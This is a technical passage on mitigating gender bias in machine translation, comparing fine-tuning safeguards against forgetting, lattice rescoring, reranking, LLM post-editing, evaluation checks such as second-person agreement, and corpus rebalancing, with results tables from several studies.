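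With the full loss, the model SMaLL-100 kept its average score of 33.0 on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that works across many languages, and its WinoMT accuracy rose from 46.2 to 67.4 percent. Two larger models lost 0.5 to 0.6 points of spBLEU. When Lee and colleagues trained SMaLL-100 with the gender term alone, it improved for about 200 steps, then its translation quality and gender accuracy both got worse very quickly. They had removed both the translation loss and the distillation loss, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

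One result in the same paper makes these protections look less necessary. For comparison, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned SMaLL-100 in the ordinary way on the 388 German template sentences. WinoMT accuracy in German rose from 57.4 to 78.0 percent, almost the same as Saunders and Byrne had reached, while spBLEU fell by only 0.2 points, from 36.0 to 35.8. The two studies used different models, test sentences and learning rates, and Lee and colleagues decided when to stop by checking accuracy on a separate set of gendered sentences. It still seems sensible to try a short run with a low learning rate first and see whether any loss is large enough to need treating.

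### What each method needs

Fine-tuning itself doesn't need the original training data, but some of the protective methods do.

| Method | Original training data | Original weights during training | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | No | No | Ordinary sentences with translations, for validation |
| EWC | A sample, used once | Yes | An importance value for every parameter |
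| Mixing | Yes, or similar text | No | Repetition of the small set if it is very small |
| Distillation | No | Yes, as a running model | Ordinary source sentences and extra computing |
| LoRA or adapters | No | Yes, frozen inside the model | Choice of size |

An engineer who has a trained model but not its training corpus can still use distillation, because the teacher supplies the targets and the source sentences can come from anywhere. The source sentences need to be varied, because distilling on only the 388 templates does little to preserve translation quality on other text.

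Substitute data may also work for EWC and mixing, as long as the text resembles what the model will translate. Another option is to keep the baseline's translation and use the adapted model only to choose between masculine and feminine forms, which avoids most of the trade-off.

### Forgetting in fine-tuned language models

Most recent work on forgetting concerns large language models that engineers fine-tune on ordinary translations. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) trained models of several sizes on some languages and tested them on others. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, most scores hardly changed. With 120,000, some got worse, and with 1.2 million the forgetting was severe. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones.

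This seems to contradict Saunders and DeNeefe, who saw more forgetting when they cut their datasets down. This is probably because they kept the number of updates fixed, so a smaller set meant more repetition, whereas a larger set normally means more updates. A few hundred sentences and a few dozen updates are both small enough to keep the risk of forgetting low.

The evidence on model size is mixed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. It also describes replay (mixing in earlier data) as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting in language models, and cites a 2026 result from Kotha and Liang that replay can even improve performance on the new task.

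Liu and Niehues found that their models forgot about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. Earlier work on code and mathematics had found that LoRA reduces forgetting. Liu and Niehues suggest that translation is different because the models can already translate well and need to change less.

Fine-tuning can also make a language model worse at following instructions. Liu and Niehues fine-tuned Llama 3 on pairs that always had English on one side, then asked for translations between two other languages, such as German into Czech. The share of output in the requested language fell from 85 to 22 percent. Writing the instructions in the target language during training and testing raised the share to 82 percent.

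Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of loss in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* by training Llama 3.1 8B on a million Spanish–English examples with a range of protective methods. The general score below averages eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills. The last two columns show how often the model complied when the prompt asked for masculine or feminine forms in Spanish (gender) or for a formal or informal tone (formality).

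| Fine-tuning | General score | Gender | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 51.5 | 86.6 |
| Ordinary | 55.8 | 17.8 | 56.1 |
| LoRA | 61.3 | 16.4 | 59.1 |
| Penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities | 57.8 | 17.9 | 56.0 |
| EWC | 65.1 | 18.2 | 55.5 |
| Mixing in 800 general and 800 gender examples | 61.7 | 77.9 | 53.7 |
| The same, with the gender prompt worded differently in training | 62.0 | 17.5 | 56.6 |

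Translation quality on COMET was about the same in all these fine-tuned models and slightly better than before fine-tuning. EWC reduced the loss in the general score from 11.0 points to 1.7. Its importance values came from 10,000 examples in Tülu 3, a public collection of instruction data, which is encouraging for engineers who don't have the original corpus. But EWC did almost nothing for gender and formality.

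Scholz and colleagues think this is because gender and formality are part of translating. They suggest that training on a million translation pairs keeps changing the parameters that control both, and that a fixed penalty is too weak to prevent this. They didn't measure how far individual parameters moved, so this remains a hypothesis. Calculating the importance values from gender and formality examples didn't help either.

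The prompt always asked for the opposite of the gender in the English sentence, for example masculine forms where the English had "she". A model that ignored this instruction and followed the pronoun would score close to zero, even though WinoMT would count its translation as correct. The fall in the gender score from 51.5 to 17.8 therefore shows that the model followed the instruction less often, not that it got worse at translating sentences about women.

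Mixing just 800 gender examples, spread over three languages, into a million ordinary ones more than restored the score. A small curated set can evidently have a strong effect even when it makes up less than a thousandth of the training data. But the effect didn't carry over to formality, and it vanished when the request was worded differently in the training examples than in the test. Anyone who relies on this remedy has to include the instructions that users will really give, in varied wordings, and Scholz and colleagues leave open whether more varied examples would be enough.

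## Using the adapted model only to correct gender

Early stopping, EWC and mixing are meant to keep the adapted model good at general translation. Another approach is to tolerate the loss in general quality and use the adapted model only to correct gender. The unchanged baseline writes the translation, and the adapted model chooses between the masculine and feminine forms of the words in it. If fine-tuning has made the adapted model confuse "week" with "month", the mistake can't reach the output, because these are not gendered forms of the same word.

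### Lattice rescoring, step by step

Saunders and Byrne call their version lattice rescoring. A lattice is a compact network of alternative word sequences, and rescoring means letting a second model choose among them. For the words "the doctor" in a sentence about a woman, it works like this:

1. The baseline translates the sentence as usual and writes *der Arzt*.
2. A transducer, which here acts as a large table of permitted substitutions, lists the gendered forms of each word. It gives *der* and *die* for *der*, and *Arzt* and *Ärztin* for *Arzt*. A word with no gendered variant maps only to itself.
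3. Combining these options produces a lattice with four paths: *der Arzt*, *der Ärztin*, *die Arzt* and *die Ärztin*.
4. The adapted model reads the English sentence and picks the most probable path.

As a formula, with *x* for the English sentence and *y*ᴮ for the baseline's translation:

*y*ᴸᴿ = argmax P_adapted(*y* | *x*), where *y* must belong to V(*y*ᴮ)

V(*y*ᴮ) is the set of all gendered variants of the baseline's translation, including the translation itself. "Argmax" selects the *y* in this set with the highest probability under the adapted model. This variant becomes the final translation, even if the adapted model assigns a higher probability to a completely different sentence.

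The transducer does not check grammar, so the lattice includes mismatches such as *die Arzt*. The adapted model has to reject them, which is easy for any reasonably good German model. A sentence with ten words that each have two forms has 1,024 paths, so the system uses beam search instead of scoring every path.

To build the German transducer, Saunders and Byrne took every distinct word on the German side of the training corpus and used morphological software to generate its other gendered forms. For Spanish and Hebrew they started from word lists based on film subtitles, and for Hebrew they used a small set of gendered suffixes. The lists almost certainly contain some non-words, but Saunders and Byrne expected the adapted model to give these a low probability.

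### Results of rescoring

The adapted model in this table is the one that Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned to convergence on the handcrafted set.

| Language | Output | BLEU | Accuracy | ΔS | M:F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Baseline | 42.7 | 60.1 | 13.4 | 3.4 |
| German | Adapted model alone | 36.5 | 85.3 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| German | Baseline, rescored | 42.5 | 81.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Spanish | Baseline | 27.8 | 49.6 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
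| Spanish | Adapted model alone | 25.3 | 72.4 | −3.9 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | Baseline, rescored | 27.7 | 68.4 | −8.0 | 1.8 |
| Hebrew | Baseline | 23.8 | 51.3 | 26.4 | 2.2 |
| Hebrew | Adapted model alone | 22.5 | 72.6 | 21.0 | 1.0 |
| Hebrew | Baseline, rescored | 23.6 | 63.8 | 12.9 | 1.3 |

Rescoring kept about 85 percent of the accuracy gain in German, 82 percent in Spanish and 58 percent in Hebrew. It lowered BLEU by at most 0.2 points, far less than using the adapted model on its own. Stopping early matters much less with this method, because most of what the model loses by training longer never affects the output.

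In German, rescoring was also clearly more accurate than EWC and scored slightly higher on BLEU. The two methods were close in Spanish. In Hebrew, EWC was 1.4 points more accurate but left far more stereotyping.

Saunders and Byrne report in their introduction an improvement of "up to 30%" with no loss of BLEU. This is the relative gain from rescoring with the model that stopped early. In Spanish, that model raised accuracy from 49.6 to 64.2, a gain of 14.6 points, or 29 percent. The relative gains with the converged model were 36 percent in German, 38 in Spanish and 24 in Hebrew.

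Hebrew kept the smallest share of its gain, probably because its baseline was weak. Rescoring can only help if the baseline has produced some form of the right noun. If the baseline translated "carpenter" as a different profession or left the word out, the lattice contains no correct path. When the adapted model translates the sentence itself, it can also use job titles it learned from the handcrafted set.

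Results from the no-overlap model, which never trained on the test's professions, offer some support for this explanation. The model raised Hebrew accuracy by only 5.2 points, but rescoring kept 4.9 of them, so most of the gain must have come from changing the gender of nouns that the baseline could already translate.

### Correcting commercial systems

Rescoring needs only the text of the first translation, so the baseline can be a system whose parameters and training data are secret. Saunders and Byrne took the WinoMT translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected from four commercial systems, built a lattice from each translated sentence and rescored it with the converged model. The table shows accuracy before and after rescoring.

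| System | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Translator | 74.1 → 82.0 | 47.3 → 65.8 | 48.1 → 63.9 |
| Google Translate | 59.4 → 80.0 | 53.1 → 68.9 | 53.7 → 64.6 |
| Amazon Translate | 62.4 → 81.8 | 59.4 → 71.1 | 50.5 → 62.8 |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6 → 78.4 | 45.6 → 66.0 | 46.6 → 62.5 |

Every score improved, and in German the gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 25.5 points to 3.6. Saunders and Byrne infer that the remaining errors depend more on the transducer and the adapted model than on how biased the first system was. Microsoft's German translations became much less stereotyped, with ΔS falling from 30.2 to 4.0, but in Hebrew ΔS was still between 10.2 and 26.9 after rescoring.

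The experiment used only WinoMT sentences, so it doesn't show how rescoring affects the commercial systems' translations of ordinary text. An engineer still needs their own translation model for the language pair, which they adapt and use for rescoring.

### What the lattice can't fix

Apart from the problem of the wrong noun, the method depends on a good list of forms. Software can generate one for German and Spanish, but many languages have no such software.

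Changing a word's gender can also change more than its ending. German uses *Schwester* for a female nurse and *Pfleger* for a male one, and software that only inflects words would not connect the two. In Spanish, "from the judge" is *del juez* for a man and *de la jueza* for a woman, so the number of words changes. Someone can add such pairs by hand, but rescoring can't produce any form missing from the list.

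The lattice also doesn't mark whose gender should change. It contains both gendered forms for everyone in the sentence, so an adapted model that has learned to give them all the gender of one pronoun can introduce new errors into a translation that was partly right.

### Reranking with a single model

In their follow-up, *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) did not use the adapted model. They asked whether the baseline's beam search already contained a translation with the right gender, ranked below the one the model would normally output.

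Their program makes a list of candidate translations, either by ordinary beam search or by a second search restricted to gendered variants of the initial translation. It then finds the pronoun in the English sentence and uses a language model, RoBERTa, to identify the person it refers to. An alignment program locates the words for that person in each candidate. The candidate gets a point for every aligned word whose grammatical gender matches the pronoun. The program chooses the candidate with the highest score, and breaks ties by taking the one to which the translation model assigns the highest probability.

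These are the WinoMT accuracies with a beam of 20:

| Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 59.0 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| Gendered variants, most probable one | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.3 |
| Ordinary beam search, reranked | 72.9 | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| Gendered variants, reranked | 81.8 | 63.5 | 62.8 |
| Lattice rescoring with an adapted model | 79.6 | 62.1 | 52.8 |
| Lattice rescoring with an adapted model, reranked | 83.6 | 73.9 | 62.9 |

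Generating gendered variants made almost no difference by itself, because the same biased model still selected the final translation. But it gave the reranker more correct translations to choose from. An ordinary list may not include any. For example, Manna and colleagues found that Llama2 and TowerBase never translated "mechanic" with the feminine Italian form *la meccanica*.

Reranking had little or no effect on BLEU. RoBERTa's mistakes in identifying the person did little harm either, since giving the program the right answer raised accuracy by only 2.4 to 2.8 points.

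Reranking the unchanged baseline's translations worked better than rescoring with an adapted model in all three languages. The Hebrew comparison is uncertain because Saunders and colleagues got only 52.8 percent from a method that had reached 63.8 percent in the original study. They suggest different settings or updates to WinoMT may explain the difference. Combining the two methods worked best, particularly in Spanish, so fine-tuning still added something that the pronoun rule didn't.

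WinoMT also suits this reranker unusually well, because the reranker chooses a translation using word alignment and morphological analysis, the same techniques WinoMT uses to score it. An error in the alignment or analysis could therefore cause the reranker to pick a wrong translation and WinoMT to score it as correct.

An explicit rule does have the advantage that people can supply the gender themselves. In one news sentence, a politician called Calderon "had led polls before election day", and no pronoun indicates gender. Earlier sentences show that Calderon is a woman. Given that information, the reranker changed the German relative pronoun from *der* to *die*.

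The rule can also cover new forms for non-binary people. The model didn't produce such forms, so Saunders and colleagues had to add one translation with placeholder forms to each of 1,826 candidate lists. The reranker selected the added translation in 92 percent of cases.

### Offering every valid version

When the English doesn't specify a person's gender, there is nothing to correct, but a system can let the user choose. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four valid Spanish translations, because each person could be a man or a woman. With *n* such people there are 2ⁿ translations, which is too many to generate one by one for a long sentence.

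Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, train a model to write a single translation with the choices built in:

(*El secretario* / *La secretaria*) *estaba* (*enojado* / *enojada*) *con* (*el jefe* / *la jefa*)

The model also links each choice to a person in the English sentence. The first two choices both refer to the secretary, so they change together and the software never produces *el secretario estaba enojada*.

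Lattice rescoring helps create the training data. A language model first finds the people of unspecified gender in an ordinary corpus. A translation model, fine-tuned on sentences with gender tags, then rescores the variants of each human translation twice, once with everyone tagged as masculine and once as feminine. Since the two results differ only in gendered forms, a program can merge them into the format above.

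Garg and colleagues measured bias as the gap between BLEU scores for masculine and feminine versions. For an ordinary model, the gap was between 5.3 and 12.5 points across six languages. Training on the new data reduced it to between 0.8 and 1.5 points for five of them and to 3.2 for Italian, for which they had no annotated training examples. General BLEU didn't change in German or Spanish and fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points in the other four.

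Apple uses the method in its Translate app to translate from English into Spanish, French and Portuguese, according to Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity*. The rescoring happens before training, so users don't have to wait for a second model. The choices are still limited to masculine and feminine.

### Language models as editors

A large language model can correct a translation without any list of forms, but then nothing restricts what it changes. So when Garg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make translations all masculine or all feminine, they discarded any change that wasn't in their list of inflections. This worked roughly as well as lattice rescoring in most languages, but in Russian it found only 58 percent of the sentences that needed alternatives, compared with 89 percent for lattice rescoring.

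Without such a check, the editing model may change more than gender. Nunziatini and Diego (2024), in *Implementing Gender-Inclusivity in MT Output using Automatic Post-Editing with LLMs*, asked two language models to make DeepL's Spanish translations gender-inclusive. Of 140 passages with problems, GPT-4 fully fixed 79 percent and PaLM2 49 percent. Both sometimes switched from a formal to an informal tone, against the client's style guide. A lattice would have prevented the changes in tone, but it couldn't have made all the corrections, because inclusive Spanish often requires rephrasing, such as replacing *empleado* ("employee") with *personal* ("staff").

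In *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) gave Lapa, a Ukrainian language model, the narrower task of correcting gender in existing translations. They prompted it with the required gender and instructions to change the profession to match without altering the sentence structure. Overall accuracy for mBART's translations rose from 81.8 to 86.9 percent.

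That average hides a weakness because six of the ten sentence templates don't specify a gender. In sentences about "Anne", accuracy after correction was only 58.0 to 70.4 percent, although Lapa had been given the information that Anne was female. Lapa also didn't always make the other words in the sentence agree with the corrected noun.

Hindi poses a different problem, because a fluent translation may contain no word that shows the person's gender. "She completed the project" can become *usne project pura kiya*, where *usne* means either "he" or "she" and the verb agrees with "project". Swapping inflections can't restore the person's gender in a sentence like this.

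Savi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation*, had GPT-4o-mini write five candidate translations per sentence, allowing it to add a word such as *mahila* ("woman"), and used a program to choose among them. Human judges found that the share of translations preserving the person's gender rose from 10.3 to 81.3 percent. However, fluency fell from 4.36 to 3.37 on a five-point scale, and the judges preferred the original translation about as often as the new one. A more cautious version, which mainly looked for candidates with a different sentence structure, barely reduced fluency but raised the share preserving gender by only 8.3 percentage points.

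All these methods need a reliable way to choose between candidates, and automatic quality scores may not be reliable enough. In *FairQE*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on pairs of translations in which only one matched the gender stated in the English. CometKiwi 22 scored the correct translation higher in 99.2 percent of German pairs but only 55.3 percent of Hindi pairs, which is close to chance. When they had a language model generate versions with the gender changed and correct the score for bias, the Hindi figure rose to 74.0 percent.

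## Checking what the model has learned

A fine-tuned model can score higher on WinoMT without learning to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The first sentence in the test shows how this can happen: "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design."

According to the answer key, "she" is the developer. Readers can work this out because designers usually like their own designs. The sentence doesn't indicate the designer's gender. A model that connects the pronoun to the right person might write *Die Entwicklerin stritt mit dem Designer*, with a female developer and the designer left in the default masculine.

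Suppose fine-tuning has instead taught the model to give everyone in the sentence the gender of the pronoun. It then writes *Die Entwicklerin stritt mit der Designerin*. WinoMT marks this as correct too, because it only checks the developer. By following this rule, the model gets the gender of every man and woman in the test right, so ΔG and ΔS are both zero. Minimal pair accuracy is also perfect, because changing "she" to "he" makes both people masculine in the translation.

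The rule is harmless in "The doctor finished her shift", which mentions only one person. But if the text introduced the designer as a man a few sentences earlier, the translation wrongly refers to him as a woman.

### Scoring the second person

Saunders and colleagues made a version of WinoMT that scores the other person in each sentence. Their measure, L2, is the percentage of sentences in which this second person has the same gender as the pronoun. L2 means little by itself, because about half the pronouns are masculine and a model that made every second person masculine would score about 50 percent. The change from the baseline, ΔL2, is more useful. It should stay near zero if the model has learned to apply the pronoun's gender only to the person it refers to.

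Rescoring the baseline's translations with a model fine-tuned on the no-overlap version of the handcrafted set raised German accuracy for the person the pronoun refers to by 22.2 points, but it raised L2, which measures the pronoun's influence on the other person, by 27.4. In Spanish, the increases were 16.7 and 29.7 points. In both languages, the pronoun's influence therefore grew more on the person it does not refer to.

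Saunders and colleagues suggest that word order may be responsible. Every sentence in the handcrafted set begins with the person the pronoun refers to, whereas about two thirds of WinoMT sentences begin with the other person mentioned. The model may simply have learned to give the pronoun's gender to whoever is mentioned first.

### Results with the correct tags

Sets V1 to V4 mark professions with gender tags. For this test, the researchers used the answer key to tag the person the pronoun refers to and left the other person untagged.

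| Fine-tuning set | German accuracy | German ΔL2 | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60.1 | – | 49.6 | – |
| No-overlap set, no tags | 82.3 | 27.4 | 66.3 | 29.7 |
| V1: one person, pronoun | 81.7 | 26.6 | 69.0 | 26.4 |
| V2: one person, no pronoun | 84.1 | 24.2 | 70.9 | 13.2 |
| V3: two people, full sentence | 77.4 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 0.3 |
| V4: two people, word list | 80.6 | 2.0 | 83.1 | 8.7 |

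BLEU on news stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline for every set, so the general quality score gives no hint of these differences.

In V2, the tag comes directly after the right word, but the model still applies it to the other person, so a more precise signal isn't enough. V3, which includes a second person of a different gender, largely solves the problem. Accuracy still rose by 17.3 points in German and 31.0 in Spanish.

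In German, V2 has the highest accuracy, but some of its lead over V3 may come from over-generalisation, because a model that makes everyone feminine can't make only the wrong person feminine.

### Results without tags and with automatic tags

Ordinary text doesn't come with the correct tags, so Saunders and colleagues also tested the models on sentences without tags and on sentences tagged by software. Each cell gives accuracy first, then ΔL2.

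| Set | German, no tags | German, automatic tags | Spanish, no tags | Spanish, automatic tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 81.5 / 26.6 | 81.7 / 26.5 | 67.3 / 29.6 | 68.5 / 31.2 |
| V2 | 71.2 / 9.2 | 83.6 / 24.8 | 52.1 / 3.5 | 69.7 / 18.4 |
| V3 | 57.5 / −5.8 | 79.9 / 3.7 | 47.9 / −2.5 | 77.7 / 6.4 |
| V4 | 60.5 / −2.0 | 79.2 / 4.6 | 48.5 / −0.6 | 80.6 / 12.6 |

Without tags, the V3 model is slightly less accurate than the baseline, and the original improvement disappears along with the over-generalisation. But V3 also lacks "his" and "her", so the model could not learn anything about pronouns from it. The result therefore doesn't show that the original improvement was only over-generalisation.

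The V2 results suggest that removing the pronoun matters a great deal. V2 still has only one person per sentence, but the untagged gain falls from 21.4 points to 11.1 in German and from 17.7 to 2.5 in Spanish. Saunders and colleagues didn't test a set with two people and a pronoun but no tags, which would be needed to find out how much of the original gain was over-generalisation. Their results leave open whether the handcrafted set teaches the model anything about whom a pronoun refers to.

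For the automatic tags, the researchers used the language model RoBERTa to predict whom the pronoun refers to. Its predictions matched the human labels in 84 percent of sentences and were equally accurate for men and women, and for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical jobs. With these tags, V3 is still far more accurate than the baseline. ΔL2 is higher than with the correct tags, as expected if RoBERTa sometimes tags the wrong person. Oddly, German accuracy is also 2.5 points higher than with the correct tags, which the paper doesn't explain. Each test sentence has only one pronoun, and the researchers warn that tagging may work less well with several.

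### Teaching neutral forms

The same study tested whether a small set can teach forms the model has never seen. The researchers added neutral sentences to each fine-tuning set, with placeholders for the neutral article and noun ending, and added the placeholders to the lattices. They then tested the models on 1,826 WinoMT sentences rewritten with "they", "them" and "their". L2 here is the share of second people who also receive a neutral form.

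| Fine-tuning set, with neutral sentences | German accuracy | German ΔL2 | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2.7 | – | 4.2 | – |
| No-overlap set, no tags | 13.5 | 28.8 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| V1 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.4 | 25.1 |
| V2 | 23.0 | 39.6 | 32.1 | 27.5 |
| V3 | 20.2 | 18.7 | 38.8 | 10.0 |
| V4 | 19.4 | 4.4 | 56.5 | 0.7 |

The baseline's few correct answers come from words such as "someone", which are already neutral. Without tags, the Spanish model hardly improved, probably because *su* can mean "his", "her" or "their" and so does not indicate gender. In German, the researchers also invented a placeholder for "their". V3 and V4 contain no such pronoun, which may be why they did worse than V1 in German.

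Even the best result, 56.5 percent, is far below the 83.1 percent that V4 reached with masculine and feminine forms. Saunders and colleagues point out that most of the neutral job titles in the test were absent from the models' training data, including the data used for fine-tuning.

### Check people who should not change

These results suggest several checks to run on both the baseline and the fine-tuned model. One is to score the gender given to the second person in each WinoMT sentence. The fine-tuned model fails if that person takes the pronoun's gender clearly more often than in the baseline's translations. Differences of a point or two mean little, because this check relies on the same imperfect alignment software as WinoMT. A stricter version would use sentences that state the second person's gender, so that any change to it is an error.

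Newer debiasing methods have failed this check badly. In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) tested their 2023 contrastive method, which moves the embeddings of sentences about women away from those of sentences about men. They counted how often the model gave the second person the opposite gender to the pronoun. A model that chose the two genders independently would do this about 50 percent of the time.

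| NLLB-200 | Right person has pronoun's gender | Second person has opposite gender |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, before → after | 72.0 → 91.2 | 34.0 → 3.0 |
| French, before → after | 66.7 → 85.0 | 36.6 → 7.8 |
| Italian, before → after | 54.1 → 72.3 | 34.6 → 7.3 |

After training, the Spanish model hardly ever gives two people in a sentence different genders, even though this result is excellent by the usual measure. This is probably because the method uses one averaged embedding for the whole sentence, which doesn't distinguish one person from another.

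Instructions to a language model can have a similar side effect. When the prompt specified the gender of the person the pronoun didn't refer to, ChatGPT 3.5 followed the instruction in 93.9 percent of Spanish translations, but its accuracy on the person the pronoun did refer to fell from 62.4 to 39.2 percent. When the prompt specified both genders, accuracy was 84.3 percent for the person the pronoun referred to and 91.1 percent for the other. Lee and colleagues also noticed that the pronoun could refer to either person in a few WinoMT sentences, so a perfect score isn't a reasonable target.

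Attention measurements from a newer model, TowerInstruct, are more encouraging. Manna and colleagues measured how much attention the model gives to "she" while generating each person's job title. In one of the most responsive attention heads, the figure was 0.19 for the person "she" refers to and 0.04 for the other. The comparison covers only sentence pairs that the model had translated correctly, and attention to the pronoun doesn't prove that it determined the translation. The study didn't score the second person's gender.

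### Check professions missing from the small set

An engineer can hold back some professions from the fine-tuning data and score them separately. If accuracy improves only for the professions in the fine-tuning data, the model has memorised job titles. In this test, Saunders and Byrne's German and Spanish models kept most of their improvement, while their Hebrew model kept only about a third.

A multilingual model allows a stricter test. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned SMaLL-100 on the 388 German template sentences and tested it on other languages. Spanish accuracy rose from 53.3 to 69.8 percent, although the fine-tuning data contained no Spanish job titles. Russian accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. With their own contrastive method, even fine-tuning on translations into Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, improved accuracy in the other languages. The fine-tuning must therefore have changed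 how the models process the English sentence.

The models may still have learned the wrong rule, since a model can apply a wrong rule to new professions and new languages just as well as the right one. Across ten languages, the template set raised average accuracy by 8.9 points, but agreement of the second person in the sentence with the pronoun also rose, by 10.4 points.

### Check natural text

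If scores rise sharply on WinoMT but hardly at all on natural text, the model has probably just adapted to short sentences about professions. Fine-tuning on the template set, for example, improves scores much less on MT-GenEval than on WinoMT.

*The power of Prompts* (Sant, Escolano and colleagues, 2024) describes two other natural tests. Gold BUG contains 1,717 human-checked sentences from real texts, in which a pronoun shows a person's gender. MuST-SHE comes from TED talks and has 1,164 examples for Spanish. Its gender clues include names and word meanings as well as pronouns, so it can show whether a model trained on "his" and "her" also handles a phrase like "my sister, an engineer".

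Natural text can also expose damage to the rest of the translation. In their 2024 study, Lee and colleagues tested the contrastive method on MT-GenEval passages in which an earlier sentence shows the person's gender. These are the results for NLLB-200:

| Language | Accuracy for women, before → after | BLEU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 70.0 → 97.0 | 44.3 → 39.8 |
| French | 54.0 → 87.5 | 36.2 → 33.8 |
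| Italian | 52.0 → 91.4 | 29.0 → 22.7 |

Getting more gender forms right should raise BLEU, so other parts of the translations must have become worse, or at least less like the references. On general text, the same method had lowered NLLB-200's spBLEU by only about half a point. An engineer should therefore measure quality on passages about people as well as on news, and read some of the changed translations.

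### Check sentences with no gender cue

Replacing "she" or "he" with "they" in the English shows how the model translates when the gender is left open. Fine-tuning that only teaches the model to follow pronouns should leave these translations mostly unchanged. If most of them switch from masculine to feminine, fine-tuning has replaced a masculine default with a feminine one. A more even split may be welcome, but the engineer should decide in advance whether that is a goal.

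Manna and colleagues found that how well a model follows pronouns is largely separate from how weak its default is. They compared two translation models built from the same language model, Gemma2. The figures are percentages for English-to-Spanish translation.

| Model | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 20.4 | 87.4 |
| GemmaX2 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| TowerPlus | 87.0 | 92.8 |

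TowerPlus adapts best to the pronoun and also has the strongest masculine default. Switching off 7 of its 672 attention heads made it fall back on that default in 27.2 percent of the Italian sentences about women that it had been getting right. It switched to the feminine in only 0.6 percent of those about men. Switching off randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

A single translation per sentence can hide how strongly a model prefers one gender. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* describes sampling 128 translations of each sentence from a model. Ideally, nearly all of them would be feminine when the sentence uses "she", and about half when it uses "they". The study tested a version of OPUS-MT that researchers had debiased by removing gender associations from the embeddings of profession words. It found that the effects on clear and ambiguous sentences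 were independent, so success on one kind doesn't predict success on the other.

### Check for over-correction

Fine-tuning can also go too far and make the model worse for men than for women. The signs are a negative ΔG, an M:F ratio below 1 and falling accuracy on sentences with "he". Saunders and Byrne regard a large negative ΔG as no better than a large positive one. Some of their German and Hebrew models were mildly over-corrected, with a ΔG as low as −6.2.

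The contrastive method had similar results in some languages. With SMaLL-100, Lee and colleagues report a ΔG of −7.8 in French and −5.1 in Spanish, but 15.0 in Ukrainian and 14.4 in Polish. (They define ΔG as a difference in accuracy instead of F₁.) The average over all ten languages is 3.9, because the negative values cancel some of the positive ones. The average absolute value is 7.7. It is therefore best to look at a multilingual model's ΔG separately for each language.

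## Debiasing the full training set, and how the results compare

Instead of fine-tuning on a small set, researchers can change the training corpus and train a new model on it. They have tried deleting sentences, repeating them, and adding hundreds of thousands of new ones. The resulting models range from one more biased than the original to one about as accurate as the best models fine-tuned on a small set.

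### Three ways to balance a corpus

A corpus of this size is too large to balance by hand. Tomalin and colleagues calculate that one person spending five seconds on each of the 34.5 million sentences in their English–German data, counting both languages, would need five and a half years of nonstop work. They therefore used three automated procedures. Each starts by finding gendered words on the English side with a list of 104 pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "son" and "daughter".

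*Downsampling* deletes every sentence pair whose English sentence has unequal numbers of male and female words. It keeps "She told him to wait" and any sentence without gendered words, but deletes "The doctor finished her shift".

*Upsampling* keeps every sentence pair and repeats some of them. The program calculates the surplus of male over female words in the whole corpus, then goes through the unbalanced sentences and adds a second copy of any that reduces the surplus, until the surplus reaches zero. In this corpus, the repeated sentences are mostly about women.

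*Counterfactual augmentation* adds gender-swapped copies of sentences to the corpus. If the corpus contains "He is a doctor" and *Er ist ein Arzt*, it adds "She is a doctor" and *Sie ist Ärztin*. This requires generating new sentences in both languages.

### Why reversing a sentence pair is hard

In English, a program can usually reverse the gender by replacing words from the list. German is much harder, as this pair and its reversal show:

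- The doctor told **his sister** that **he** was tired. *Der Arzt sagte seiner Schwester, dass er müde sei.*
- The doctor told **her brother** that **she** was tired. *Die Ärztin sagte ihrem Bruder, dass sie müde sei.*

Three English words and five German words change. Both parts of *seiner* have to change, because its stem shows that the doctor is a man and its ending shows that the sibling is a woman. The program also can't replace every *er* with *sie*. In *Er kaufte den Tisch, weil er billig war* ("He bought the table because it was cheap"), the first *er* refers to the buyer and the second to the table, which is grammatically masculine whoever buys it.

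The gender changes also have to match across the two languages. One sentence in Naik and colleagues' French data was "He didn't wait around for the reporter to come calling." Their software changed "He" to "She" in the English. In the French, it kept *Il* and made the reporter a woman, *la journaliste*. Both new sentences are grammatical, but a different person has changed gender in each.

The software came from a 2019 method by Zmigrod and colleagues, which reverses the gender of one noun per sentence and of the words that agree with it. It needed a good deal of repair because it rarely changed French or Italian articles, and the component that generates new word forms often left the profession noun unchanged. To keep errors down, Naik and colleagues also selected their sentences too strictly for the method to rebalance a whole corpus. From a Spanish corpus of 76.9 million pairs, they ended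 up with about 200 originals to reverse, although their limit of ten per profession would have allowed nearly 2,000.

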